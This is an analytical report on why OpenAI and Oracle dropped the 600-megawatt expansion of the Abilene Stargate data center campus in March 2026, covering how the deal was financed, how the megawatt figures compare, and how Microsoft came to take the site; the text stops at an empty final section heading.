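# The dropped Stargate expansion at Abilene in March 2026 as evidence about OpenAI's computing needs, its financing and its ties to Microsoft

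## What is the Abilene campus, and who builds, rents and uses it?

The Abilene campus consists of eight data center buildings in the north of Abilene, Texas. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, trains and runs its AI models there on Nvidia chips. The campus has a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts and is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. In September 2025, OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle announced a possible expansion onto nearby land. They dropped the plan in March 2026, and within three weeks Microsoft had taken the expansion site. Some observers concluded that OpenAI needed less computing power than it had claimed. Others concluded that money was short, that new chips were arriving faster than data centers could be built, or that ties between OpenAI and Microsoft were weakening. How far the decision supports any of these explanations depends a good deal on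 what the companies had promised each other.

### Stargate

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 21, 2025) described Stargate as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its first equity funders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an Emirati AI investment fund. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. OpenAI gave no figure for power at that point. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (July 2025) described the January commitment as including 10 gigawatts, the figure now usually cited with the $500 billion. Later press reports often put "up to" before both numbers.

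By July, OpenAI was also using "Stargate" more loosely, for its whole infrastructure platform, including separate partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Abilene fits this meaning better than the original one. OpenAI uses the campus and counts it toward the total, but the campus is older than Stargate. Construction began in June 2024, and the first plan, according to Raffetto in *Crusoe begins second phase of Abilene data center, adding six buildings*, was for Oracle to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft, which would let OpenAI use it. Stargate itself had no financial involvement there, according to The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega facility*, a summary of a Financial Times report from May 2025.

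### Who pays whom

Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land at Abilene, secures the grid connection and manages the energy, while Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center. Crusoe (2026) described this split in July 2026, when the two companies announced another joint campus. Crusoe leases its plot from Lancium, according to the industry directory Baxtel's *Lancium*. Lancium has borrowed for its part through a $600 million debt package, which Pulse 2.0's *Lancium* says went first to Abilene. If Crusoe left, Lancium would lose its rent but keep land with a large working substation, which is probably the easiest asset in the chain of leases to rent out again.

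Crusoe, the developer, builds the campus and rents it out through a $15 billion joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, as Verdict reported when work on the last six buildings began. For the first phase, the venture took a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), which advised on the loan, noted that a Fortune 100 company had already leased the whole project long-term. A lender to a project like this relies on the rent for repayment, so a developer whose tenant withdraws before signing has little to borrow against. Crusoe had this problem in Wyoming, where it halted a project after failing to win customers, including Google, as Collins (2026) reported in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data*.

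Oracle is the tenant at Abilene and buys the computers. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would lease the site for 15 years, buy around 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $40 billion, and lease the computing power to OpenAI (DBTA, *Oracle Makes $40B Deal with NVIDIA for AI Data Center in Texas*). The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter (Reuters text in Deccan Chronicle, *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips For OpenAI's US Data*). At least the chip count has other support, because Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 chips of this generation, called Blackwell, per building, or 400,000 across eight buildings.

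This leaves Oracle exposed if OpenAI walks away, because Oracle would still owe Crusoe's venture the rent and would own several hundred thousand aging chips. Its losses would depend on whether other customers wanted the chips. Demand was strong in September 2026, when Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that chip capacity up for renewal that quarter had gone for 20% more than under the old contracts, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. But in a general slump in demand for AI computing, OpenAI would be most likely to leave and replacements would be hardest to find. Oracle has since shifted some of the risk to customers. In its results for fiscal year 2026, Oracle said that customers in many of its newer large contracts prepay for the chips or supply their own.

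OpenAI, the end user, buys computing as a service, and its accounts reflect this. At the end of March 2026 it had less than $750 million of lease liabilities and about $665 billion of purchase commitments, most of them for computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, which drew on reporting by The Information. If Oracle or Crusoe failed to deliver, OpenAI would lose time and capacity but not a building. Such a loss could still matter, since OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was trained at Abilene, according to Magouyrk. In August 2026, however, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus directly from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy, as reported by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

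An expansion at Abilene arranged the same way therefore needed both a lease between Crusoe and Oracle and a computing contract between Oracle and OpenAI.

### Megawatts, buildings and chips

The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) equated 600 megawatts with the demand of roughly 450,000 to 600,000 homes.

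A data center's power can be counted in two ways, and companies often don't say which they are using. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and lighting, while IT power is the part that reaches the computers. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers through satellite images and permits. The ratio is higher at the existing Abilene campus, where Crusoe quotes 1.2 gigawatts for the whole campus and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 megawatts of IT power, or 103 per building. For the neighboring site that Microsoft took, Crusoe (2026) announced 900 megawatts and two buildings with 336 megawatts of IT power each, or 672 in all.

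The distinction may explain part of the difference between the 600-megawatt expansion that OpenAI and Oracle described and the 900-megawatt campus that Crusoe described later. If the 600 megawatts was IT power, the whole facility would draw around 800 megawatts, which would close most of the gap. This is a guess, because neither OpenAI nor Oracle said which measure it used.

Power is also an imperfect guide to computing, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI measures computing in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and estimates that the existing campus has about 1.02 million. It expects Microsoft to install Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, at the expansion site. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* therefore projects 1.48 million H100-equivalents there on less IT power, or nearly 80% more computing per megawatt than at the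 existing campus.

Electricity, buildings and chips also arrive at different times, as they did at Abilene. The first two buildings could start early because a 200-megawatt substation already stood on the land. Crews began clearing the ground around the end of May 2024, Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025, and Epoch AI judges that the first building was fully running by late September and the second by late December. The other six needed a second, much larger substation, which the contractor Mortenson finished energizing in March 2026. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above on March 24, but a month later Oracle still described only 200 megawatts as operational, the equivalent of two buildings. Even specialists can misjudge from outside which buildings are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published in April, counted four, but Epoch AI later moved the start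 of the second pair to May.

In September 2025 Oracle expected all eight buildings to be complete in mid-2026. By September 2026 it had handed over six, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November.

So a "completion date" can mean when the power is on, when the tenant takes over the building, or when the chips are working. Crusoe expects to energize the first building on the expansion site in mid-2027, while Epoch AI, based on a regulatory filing, projects that it will be operational that September. Nvidia releases new chips on a separate schedule. Oracle planned its first deliveries of Rubin chips for the autumn of 2026, at other sites, when the last Blackwell buildings at Abilene were barely finished. Anyone who commits to a building two years ahead must therefore also guess which chips will be worth installing in it.

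### The 4.5-gigawatt agreement

On July 22, 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced an agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States, in addition to Abilene. By September, OpenAI was describing the capacity as "up to 4.5 gigawatts" and valuing the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year. That is about twice the $30 billion a year that the Wall Street Journal had earlier reported OpenAI would pay Oracle, a figure repeated in the newsletter article *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. Payments that rise as sites open might explain some of the difference.

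At Abilene, Oracle rents specific buildings from Crusoe's venture. Its 4.5-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI instead covers an amount of capacity, and the two companies named no locations when they announced it. Oracle has to find developers and sign a lease for each campus. Three sites followed in September: Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and a Midwest site later revealed to be in Wisconsin. By April 2026, Epoch AI listed four campuses besides Abilene where it expected Oracle to own the hardware: these three and one in Michigan. Their projected facility power totaled 6.9 gigawatts.

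Oracle's leases also run far longer than the five years OpenAI described for the deal. A regulatory filing quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals in the last* shows $248 billion of additional lease commitments at the end of November 2025, substantially all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Those leases are not all for OpenAI, but they suggest what Oracle commits to when it adds a site.

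### What "potential" meant

A data center project usually passes through several stages of commitment before anyone owes rent. It may begin as a public target, which a company announces without owing it to anyone. In a letter of intent, a developer and a prospective tenant write down the main terms, such as size, price and dates. Both normally remain free to leave, though they may agree not to negotiate with anyone else for a time. An option is stronger because the tenant pays for the right to take the site before a deadline, and the developer has to hold it until then. A signed lease obliges the tenant to pay for years, and the developer uses it to borrow money. Projects can skip stages, and news reports tend to call all of them "commitments".

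The Abilene expansion was near the bottom of this ladder. On September 23, 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote of "an additional potential expansion of 600 megawatts" near the flagship site, and an Oracle (2025) fact sheet with the same date also calls it potential. Neither mentions a letter of intent, an option or a lease. Fortune's report that day dropped the qualifier and described an expansion that "will draw 600 megawatts". Crews began clearing the land in November, but a developer can do that at its own risk. The best evidence that nobody had signed a lease is from March 6, 2026, when *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*, a Reuters article by Babu and Singh, relayed a report that negotiations had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The expansion was more than a bare target, since it had a place, a size and a developer in negotiations.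 There may also have been a private letter of intent or option.

OpenAI's September announcement explicitly includes the expansion's 600 megawatts in the "over 5.5 gigawatts" that it said the Oracle sites could deliver. The headline total for all of Stargate, "nearly 7 gigawatts", probably includes them too. OpenAI's list of what went into that total leaves out the expansion, but the 5.5 gigawatts and the 1.5 gigawatts from two further sites with SoftBank add up to 7.

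This sum is correct only if the 5.5 gigawatts include the existing Abilene campus. Oracle's fact sheet says they do, while OpenAI's wording suggests they do not. Oracle's version is more plausible, because adding another 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene would push the total past 8. It also leaves about 4.3 gigawatts for the three new sites and the expansion together, close to the 4.5 in the July agreement. This isn't certain, because the total also included CoreWeave projects of unstated size. If those were large enough, the total could reach "nearly 7" gigawatts without the expansion.

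Still, the 600 megawatts were most likely one proposed way to fill part of the 4.5-gigawatt agreement. Reuters' source said much the same in March 2026, when they said that the capacity would move to another campus and that the 4.5 gigawatts remained on track. If so, OpenAI and Oracle could drop the expansion without reducing the computing they had agreed on.

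## What was dropped in March 2026, what stayed, and who took the site?

In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a proposed lease on the expansion site after months of talks. They kept the existing campus, and Bloomberg, Reuters and Oracle described the 4.5-gigawatt agreement as continuing. Microsoft then rented the expansion site, where Crusoe is building a somewhat larger campus than the one OpenAI had announced. Many people did not distinguish the existing campus from the expansion site beside it, and Oracle's public replies did not clear this up because they never mentioned the expansion lease.

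### The report of March 6

Bloomberg broke the news on Friday, March 6, in *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), by Ed Ludlow, Brody Ford and Dina Bass, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to the full text, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026), Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had been talking since the middle of 2025 about enlarging the site from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2.0, but Oracle and OpenAI had now decided against the "tentative plans to lease a large expansion". The sources blamed financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own demand.

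Bloomberg reported from the start that construction of the existing campus continued, that parts of it were already running, and that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track. It did not report that OpenAI was abandoning Abilene. Oracle's shares closed only 1.2% lower that day, which suggests that most investors didn't conclude that it was.

After Bloomberg's article appeared, Sachin Katti, who runs computing infrastructure at OpenAI, confirmed its main point on X, writing that OpenAI had considered expanding the flagship site but had chosen to put the additional capacity "in other locations". This is the firmest evidence for the withdrawal, because it comes from a named executive of the company that would have used the site. Katti described the withdrawal as OpenAI's choice, while Bloomberg's sources said negotiations had failed. Both accounts could be true, but OpenAI would have an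 obvious reason to present failed talks as a choice.

The same day, Babu and Singh of Reuters cited a source familiar with the matter, who said that the 600 megawatts would now come from one of the other campuses under construction and that two of Abilene's eight buildings were running. They also reported that the 4.5-gigawatt plan remained on track. They did not attribute this statement, but it directly follows the source's remarks, and Bloomberg had reported the same thing.

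The source named no campus and gave no date, and the remark could describe either of two plans. If Oracle enlarged another campus by 600 megawatts, OpenAI would end up with as much computing capacity as it had planned. If Oracle counted capacity that it already intended to build there, OpenAI's sites would total up to 600 megawatts less than OpenAI had listed in September 2025. Katti's phrase "other locations" is no more specific.

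### Oracle's replies

Oracle responded on Monday, March 9, in a post on X that called recent media coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Oracle wrote that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", with two buildings fully operational and the rest of the campus on track. It also said it had "completed leasing for the additional 4.5GW", as quoted by Capacity.

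None of this contradicts what Bloomberg had reported about the expansion. By using the word "lockstep", Oracle does seem to be responding to another part of the article. Bloomberg's sources had said that reliability problems were straining relations between Oracle and Crusoe, after winter weather affected liquid cooling equipment and took buildings offline for days. Crusoe had already told Bloomberg that the companies were "operating in lockstep", so the two had probably agreed on the wording. Oracle didn't specify what it was calling "false", but it may have meant the alleged strain or some other report from the weekend.

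The claim about leasing is more informative. If Oracle had leased enough for the whole 4.5 gigawatts by March 9, it could meet its agreement with OpenAI without the expansion site. But Oracle did not say which sites it was counting or when it had signed for them, so readers could not tell whether it had replaced the 600 megawatts or had never depended on them.

Ludlow replied on X shortly afterwards that the two companies "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease", while their separate 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track and included a site near Detroit. The post repeated Bloomberg's report and made its scope clearer. Ludlow introduced the text with "From our story", and Friday's article had already made both points, so Tom's Hardware's description of the post as a correction is misleading.

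Oracle posted again early on Tuesday, March 10, the day it reported its quarterly results. "Any claim that the planned capacity at this site is delayed is inaccurate," it wrote, as quoted by Asianet Newsable. Oracle also said Abilene was on schedule, with 200 megawatts already operational, and that recent reports showed "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how companies build and run AI data centers.

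Whether this sentence bears on the expansion depends on what Oracle meant by "planned capacity at this site". If Oracle meant the eight buildings, it doesn't. Oracle can't sensibly have meant the expansion, which it was no longer getting. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* pointed out that neither of Oracle's posts mentioned the expansion lease. So Oracle never denied the one thing Bloomberg had presented as news. It denied a separate claim, that the existing campus was late, which later events can test.

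We can only guess why Oracle reacted so strongly. Tom's Hardware pointed to a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the company of poor disclosure about the buildout. The timing of Oracle's results may have mattered too. Oracle had reacted similarly in December 2025, after Bloomberg reported that it was postponing the completion of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. A spokesperson told Reuters that no site was delayed (Ashraf, *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*). Co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk had said on that quarter's earnings call that Abilene was on track.

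A forged screenshot of a LinkedIn post, supposedly an insider's account of the affair by a "Michael Su", also circulated around March 9.

### Nvidia, Meta and then Microsoft

Crusoe now had cleared land but no tenant. Bloomberg reported on March 6 that Crusoe was already talking to Meta, with Nvidia's help. Bloomberg's sources said that Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and begun courting Meta as a tenant because it wanted the new buildings to use its own chips, not those of its rival AMD. Nvidia had some reason to worry, since Meta had agreed only the month before to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD equipment.

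The sum is large for a deposit, but it is less than half a percent of the $40 billion that Oracle reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips for the existing campus. Bloomberg did not report what rights the deposit bought, or whether Crusoe would have to return it if another company took the site. Its account relies entirely on unnamed sources, who warned that the talks with Meta could still change. Meta declined to comment and Nvidia did not respond.

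On March 24, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had agreed to rent the roughly 700-megawatt site. Babu summarized the report for Reuters in *Microsoft to rent Texas data center dropped by Oracle and OpenAI*. Microsoft said it had nothing to share, and Oracle declined to comment, according to a later version of the Reuters story.

Babu also cited a source familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle had not changed. Dropping the expansion would not have changed them if the companies had never signed anything for it. The source did not address Oracle's contracts with Crusoe, the location of the 600 megawatts, or whether Oracle was delivering on time. Reuters did not say who employed this source or the one it had quoted on March 6. They may be the same person, and that person may work for a company that wanted the story to get less attention.

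On Friday, March 27, three weeks after Bloomberg's first report, Crusoe announced a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft in Abilene, next to the existing one. The announcement included a statement from Noelle Walsh, Microsoft's president of cloud operations and innovation, but gave no rent or lease term and did not name OpenAI, Oracle, Meta or Nvidia. In the Associated Press article *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, O'Brien (2026) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI would be neighbors and that, according to Katti, OpenAI had more than half a dozen other sites under development in the United States.

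Katti confirmed the withdrawal after Bloomberg's first article, and Crusoe confirmed the Microsoft deal three days after the second. This makes the unnamed sources' account of Nvidia's deposit more believable, but it remains unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether Nvidia got what it wanted. Epoch AI expects Microsoft to fill the buildings with Nvidia's Rubin chips, but Crusoe's announcement referred only to the next generation of chips, without naming a supplier.

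### What the megawatt figures measure

Between September 2025 and March 2026, companies and reporters gave at least five different sizes for the expansion site. Most of the differences arise because some figures refer to facility power and others to IT power.

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 600 megawatts | OpenAI, September 2025 | The possible expansion for OpenAI, probably in IT power |
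| About 800 megawatts | The step from 1.2 to about 2.0 gigawatts in Bloomberg's report of March 6 | The same expansion, probably in facility power |
| Roughly 700 megawatts | Bloomberg's report of March 24, in Babu | Microsoft's campus, probably in IT power, rounded |
| 672 megawatts | Crusoe, March 27, as two buildings of 336 | Microsoft's campus in IT power |
| 900 megawatts | Crusoe, March 27 | Microsoft's whole campus, and the output of its power plant |
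| 2.1 gigawatts | Crusoe, March 27 | The existing campus (1.2) and Microsoft's campus (0.9) together |

Only the last three rows are certain, because for them Crusoe said what it was counting. The 900 megawatts for Microsoft's campus are 1.34 times the 672 megawatts, close to the typical ratio of 1.3.

Bloomberg's figures support the guess that OpenAI's 600 megawatts were IT power. The existing 1.2 gigawatts are facility power, so the 2.0 gigawatts presumably are too, which would make the expansion about 800 megawatts of facility power. That is 1.33 times OpenAI's 600 megawatts, almost the same ratio of facility power to IT power as at Microsoft's campus. If this is right, OpenAI and Bloomberg were describing the same plan, and Microsoft's campus is about 12% larger than that plan in both IT power and facility power.

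The plan may instead have grown from 600 to 800 megawatts during the talks. "About 2.0" is also approximate, and small changes to it would spoil the fit. Fortune, reporting the expansion in 2025, took the 600 megawatts to be the power the site would draw, although it may only have been paraphrasing the announcement. Still, Microsoft did not necessarily take 50% more than OpenAI had wanted, even though a direct comparison of 600 and 900 megawatts suggests it did.

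O'Brien called the 2.1 gigawatts "computing capacity", but the figure includes power for cooling and everything else on the site. The computers in all ten buildings will get about 1.5 gigawatts. OpenAI has the use of only eight of those buildings, and its part of Abilene was 1.2 gigawatts both before and after March.

### Microsoft's campus

Each of the two buildings Crusoe plans for Microsoft will have more than three times the IT power of one of the eight it built for Oracle. Together, the two will therefore supply about 80% as much power to computers as the existing eight. Crusoe said the new buildings would support the dense racks that coming generations of chips require.

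Microsoft's buildings also get their electricity from a different source. The existing campus draws mainly on the regional grid and has a 350-megawatt gas plant that Oracle has described as backup, O'Brien reported. Microsoft's buildings get a battery system and a dedicated 900-megawatt plant "behind the meter", which supplies them without going through the public grid. One likely reason is that the existing campus needs the whole grid connection, which Crusoe (2025) put at 1.2 gigawatts, equal to the full capacity of its eight buildings. A second large campus would have had to wait for more grid power or generate its own.

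When Crusoe announced the campus, crews were still clearing and preparing the land, and the company expected to energize the first building in mid-2027. Epoch AI gives later dates of September 17, 2027 for the first building and November 11 for the second. The two timelines are compatible because a building with power still needs working computers. The first building of the existing campus took about three months to go from its first chips to full operation.

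Epoch AI took both dates from regulatory filings, in which developers state when they expect to finish fitting out offices and data halls. Such dates have a mixed record at Abilene. The date for Building 2 of the existing campus, December 24, 2025, matched Epoch AI's reading of satellite images. But on March 24, 2026, Building 4 was not yet fully running, although its date had passed. Epoch AI's page on Microsoft's campus, last updated in July 2026, lists no high-resolution image more recent than January, two months before the deal. September 2027 is best treated as a planned date that is more likely to move later than earlier.

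### Did the existing campus arrive on time?

Building deliveries at Abilene sped up after March, although the last six buildings came later than Crusoe and Oracle had first said. Deliveries should have slowed or stopped if OpenAI or Oracle had quietly cut back there, so the faster pace supports the statement by Reuters' source that the agreements were unchanged. Outsiders can't confirm this directly because they can't read the agreements.

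When construction of those six buildings began in March 2025, Crusoe expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of that year and complete the other six in mid-2026. Crusoe says it energized the first two less than a year after work started in June 2024, which would meet the target. Oracle still gave mid-2026 for the other six in September 2025, as did Tom's Hardware in March 2026. In its March 27 announcement, Crusoe wrote that it expected to complete them "by the end of 2026".

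That was 17 days after Oracle had called any talk of delay inaccurate. Neither company explained the new date. Oracle may have been referring to the delivery dates in its contract with OpenAI, which are not public and may have been later all along. Crusoe may also have meant a different stage of "completion". But Crusoe used nearly the same words for the same six buildings in both announcements, and the date moved by up to half a year, so the campus was late by what the companies had told the public.

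Satellite images also cast doubt on whether the whole campus would be ready by mid-2026. In mid-January 2026, Epoch AI saw that Building 3 apparently had all its power and cooling equipment, and estimated that it was about three months from operation. It took at least four. On March 24, Building 6 still had no chillers, the large cooling units that a building needs before it can run.

Epoch AI was too optimistic in its April report, which counted four buildings as running. Its *Changelog* (2026) records a correction on April 22, after Oracle posted the same 200-megawatt figure as on March 10. Epoch AI moved its dates for Buildings 3 and 4 from April 1 to late May, and for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November.

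Oracle's 200 megawatts cover two of the campus's eight buildings, or a quarter of it. Dividing them by the campus's 1.2 gigawatts gives only a sixth, evidently because the 200 megawatts count only IT power. Crusoe's figures can mislead in the same way, since it describes the first phase as "two 100 MW buildings" and then gives 1.2 gigawatts for all eight.

The pace picked up in the spring. In a summary of its largest sites, released with its annual results on June 10, Oracle said it had delivered 42% of Abilene's total capacity, with the rest to follow "in the subsequent quarters". According to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*, Oracle promised another 35% within three months, which would have brought the total to 77%. On September 10, Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, 618 megawatts or 75% of the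 total, as Constellation Research reported. That was two percentage points below Oracle's forecast, a gap that might be due to rounding.

The June figure counts more against the original schedule, because Oracle had handed over only 42% of the campus by June 10, nearly the middle of 2026. It also suggests that Epoch AI's corrected timeline was still a little early. That timeline showed four buildings, or 50% of the campus, running by May 23, but 42% is equivalent to fewer than three and a half buildings.

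Oracle's percentages match the chip numbers it reported almost exactly. Magouyrk said in September that Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 from March to May. The full campus is to have about 400,000 chips, so Oracle delivered 17% of them in the spring and 33% in the summer. Two buildings make up 25% of the campus, and adding the spring deliveries brings the total to 42%, while the summer deliveries bring it to 75%.

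This means that Oracle's numbers agree with one another, and that before March it had delivered little or nothing at Abilene beyond the first two buildings. Nearly all the inputs come from Oracle, so this isn't independent proof. Epoch AI's timeline doesn't independently confirm Oracle's account of Buildings 5 and 6 either, because it took their date from the same earnings call. Its satellite images are at least compatible with that account, since they showed the last four buildings roofed on July 28, with work continuing inside. Oracle's companywide figures are less useful here because they cover all its sites. In March it said that it had delivered more than 400 megawatts to customers in the previous quarter, 90% of it on or ahead of schedule, as Fortune (2026) reported.

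Oracle's position has some support. According to dates from Crusoe and Epoch AI, the first two buildings took between three and six months to go from energizing to full operation. If the mid-2026 target referred only to construction and power, the chips in the last buildings would have come into service in the autumn or winter anyway, and the delay was weeks or a few months. But OpenAI needs working chips, and in September 2025 neither company had told the public to expect them half a year after "completion".

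The evidence for Buildings 7 and 8 is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that they were operational on November 1, but nobody had announced it. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 then took about seven more months to become operational. But after the April correction, Epoch AI's date for Building 3 was May 23, which makes it eight months and, by the same reasoning, puts Building 8 in late November.

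Oracle's latest statement, issued on November 20 and mainly about its finances, supports the later date by calling the Abilene campus "nearly complete". Oracle probably wouldn't have said "nearly" if all eight buildings had been in full service for almost three weeks, although it may have meant that only minor works remained. It gave no percentage or final date. Unless the last building hits an unexpected problem, the campus should still be finished by the end of 2026, the deadline Crusoe set in March, which is about half a year later than its original one.

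## Why did OpenAI turn the expansion down?

OpenAI probably turned the expansion down because the site would have had no electricity for about a year, and by then OpenAI wanted to be installing newer chips at other campuses. Oracle seems to have given up the site separately, some weeks later, for reasons that are less clear. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg or The Information, a technology news site. The only executive who commented by name, OpenAI's Sachin Katti, confirmed the decision but did not explain it.

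### Four explanations

Bloomberg's sources said that the negotiations had dragged on over financing, but the article did not report what each party had asked for. Tom's Hardware later wrote that "financing negotiations failed", which goes a little further than Bloomberg's sources, who had said only that financing complicated the talks before they failed.

Money could easily have been an obstacle. The Information put the likely cost of setting up and running the site, including the Nvidia chips, in the tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI would have had to promise payments large enough to justify both Crusoe's borrowing and Oracle's purchase of the chips. But Microsoft took the site within three weeks, so if money was the problem, the cause was probably the terms offered to Oracle and OpenAI rather than the site itself.

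The same sources blamed OpenAI's "often-changing demand forecasting", according to the full article in Insurance Journal. This sounds like a complaint from Oracle or Crusoe, who had to plan around the forecasts, although the article doesn't say where the sources worked. The forecasts could have changed in their dates, locations or choice of chips without OpenAI wanting less computing power. Any such change makes it harder to sign a 15-year lease, the term Oracle reportedly accepted at the existing campus. It would also make lenders wary, so the changing forecasts may be one reason the financing was slow.

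OpenAI's plans seem to have been loose. On February 23, Anissa Gardizy of The Information wrote that people in the data center industry, and even inside OpenAI, had spent the past year joking that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". The joke doesn't show why OpenAI turned down the Abilene expansion, but Gardizy reported it two weeks before that news, so she wasn't writing with hindsight.

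Gardizy gave a different explanation on March 9 in "The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion in Abilene". According to Tom's Hardware's summary, the expansion site would not have power for about a year, and by then Nvidia's Rubin chips would be available. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* adds that Oracle had pushed OpenAI to take six more buildings, but OpenAI planned instead to buy Rubin chips for a different data center.

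This explanation has fewer sources than it appears. The Decoder credited Bloomberg, and so did TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* when it mentioned power delays. But the Bloomberg article, as reprinted in Insurance Journal, mentions neither a power delay nor Rubin. The claim probably comes from The Information alone. If so, its repetition elsewhere is not further evidence for it.

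The estimate that power was "roughly a year" away has some physical support. According to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026), the expansion would have needed either new substations and large transformers or a substantial on-site power plant with its own fuel supply. Both take a long time to build. Crusoe (2026) later expected to energize Microsoft's first building in mid-2027, about 15 months after OpenAI's withdrawal became public. Developers have good reason to announce the earliest date they can defend, so "roughly a year" was, if anything, optimistic. Crusoe may have offered OpenAI a different power supply from the one it is building for Microsoft, but if it had a much faster option, it would probably have used it for Microsoft too.

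The last explanation is that the liquid cooling failed during the winter. According to Bloomberg's sources, the outage took buildings offline for days and strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe. TechRadar reported that it had damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. This is probably a mistake, because TechRadar was summarizing Bloomberg and seems to have confused the companies again a few lines later. There it reported that Meta was discussing the site with OpenAI, whereas Babu and Singh, its apparent source, wrote that Meta was considering a lease from Crusoe.

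Bloomberg reported the strain as an additional problem and didn't say that the outage had ended the talks. TechRadar then wrote that the outage could have contributed to OpenAI's decision, and Tom's Hardware listed both the outage and the financing as coming before the withdrawal. Other outlets seem to have strengthened the causal claim as they retold the story.

Still, the outage may have been serious enough to annoy OpenAI. Epoch AI's timeline shows only two buildings fully running that winter, so if "buildings", plural, went offline for days, both were probably affected. Together they held about 255,000 H100-equivalents, all the computing power OpenAI had in full operation at Abilene.

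The outage is the least convincing of the four possible reasons for OpenAI to refuse the site. OpenAI would not have avoided closed-loop liquid cooling by moving elsewhere. At least six of the seven Stargate sites use it, according to Epoch AI, including those in Wisconsin and Michigan, where winters are much colder than in Abilene. The outage also did not deter Microsoft, whose buildings will use Crusoe's closed-loop cooling too, according to Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Microsoft Campus*.

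### OpenAI and Oracle may have left at different times

The Information described two separate decisions by OpenAI and Oracle, while most coverage treated them as a single joint decision. OpenAI declined to expand "several weeks" before the news broke. Oracle still planned to expand the site for a different AI customer, according to someone involved in the talks, and dropped that plan only "last weekend".

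Gardizy was writing on a Monday, so "last weekend" could mean March 7 and 8 or the weekend before. If Oracle gave up on March 7 or 8, Bloomberg's Friday report that Oracle had withdrawn was a day or two early. If Oracle gave up a week earlier, Nvidia had only a few days to pay Crusoe a deposit and start courting Meta, unless Nvidia began while Oracle was still interested. Either way, Crusoe was probably talking to others before Oracle left, so Oracle may have had no exclusive right to the site, or may have let one lapse.

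If this sequence is right, OpenAI's changing needs can't explain why Oracle dropped a plan to serve another customer. Late power is also a poor explanation for Oracle's withdrawal, because Oracle presumably knew about the delay when it decided to carry on without OpenAI. The Decoder's statement that both sides passed because of the power therefore fits badly with The Information's account, unless Oracle's other customer didn't want to wait.

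That leaves the possibilities that Oracle disliked the financing terms, that its relations with Crusoe worsened, or that the other customer lost interest. Strained relations are a more plausible reason for Oracle than for OpenAI, since Oracle would have been Crusoe's tenant for many years. But Oracle was reportedly willing to take more buildings from Crusoe after OpenAI had said no, and the outage had probably happened by then.

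A later article about Microsoft's interest supports part of this account. In it, Gardizy and Miles Kruppa of The Information wrote that Oracle had "walked away from the same opportunity", citing one person with direct knowledge of the discussions and another who had been briefed. This makes it more likely that Oracle had its own opportunity to refuse, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI left first. The article also comes from the same publication as the earlier report and shares a reporter with it. The claim about another customer rests on one person's account.

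### Katti's statement

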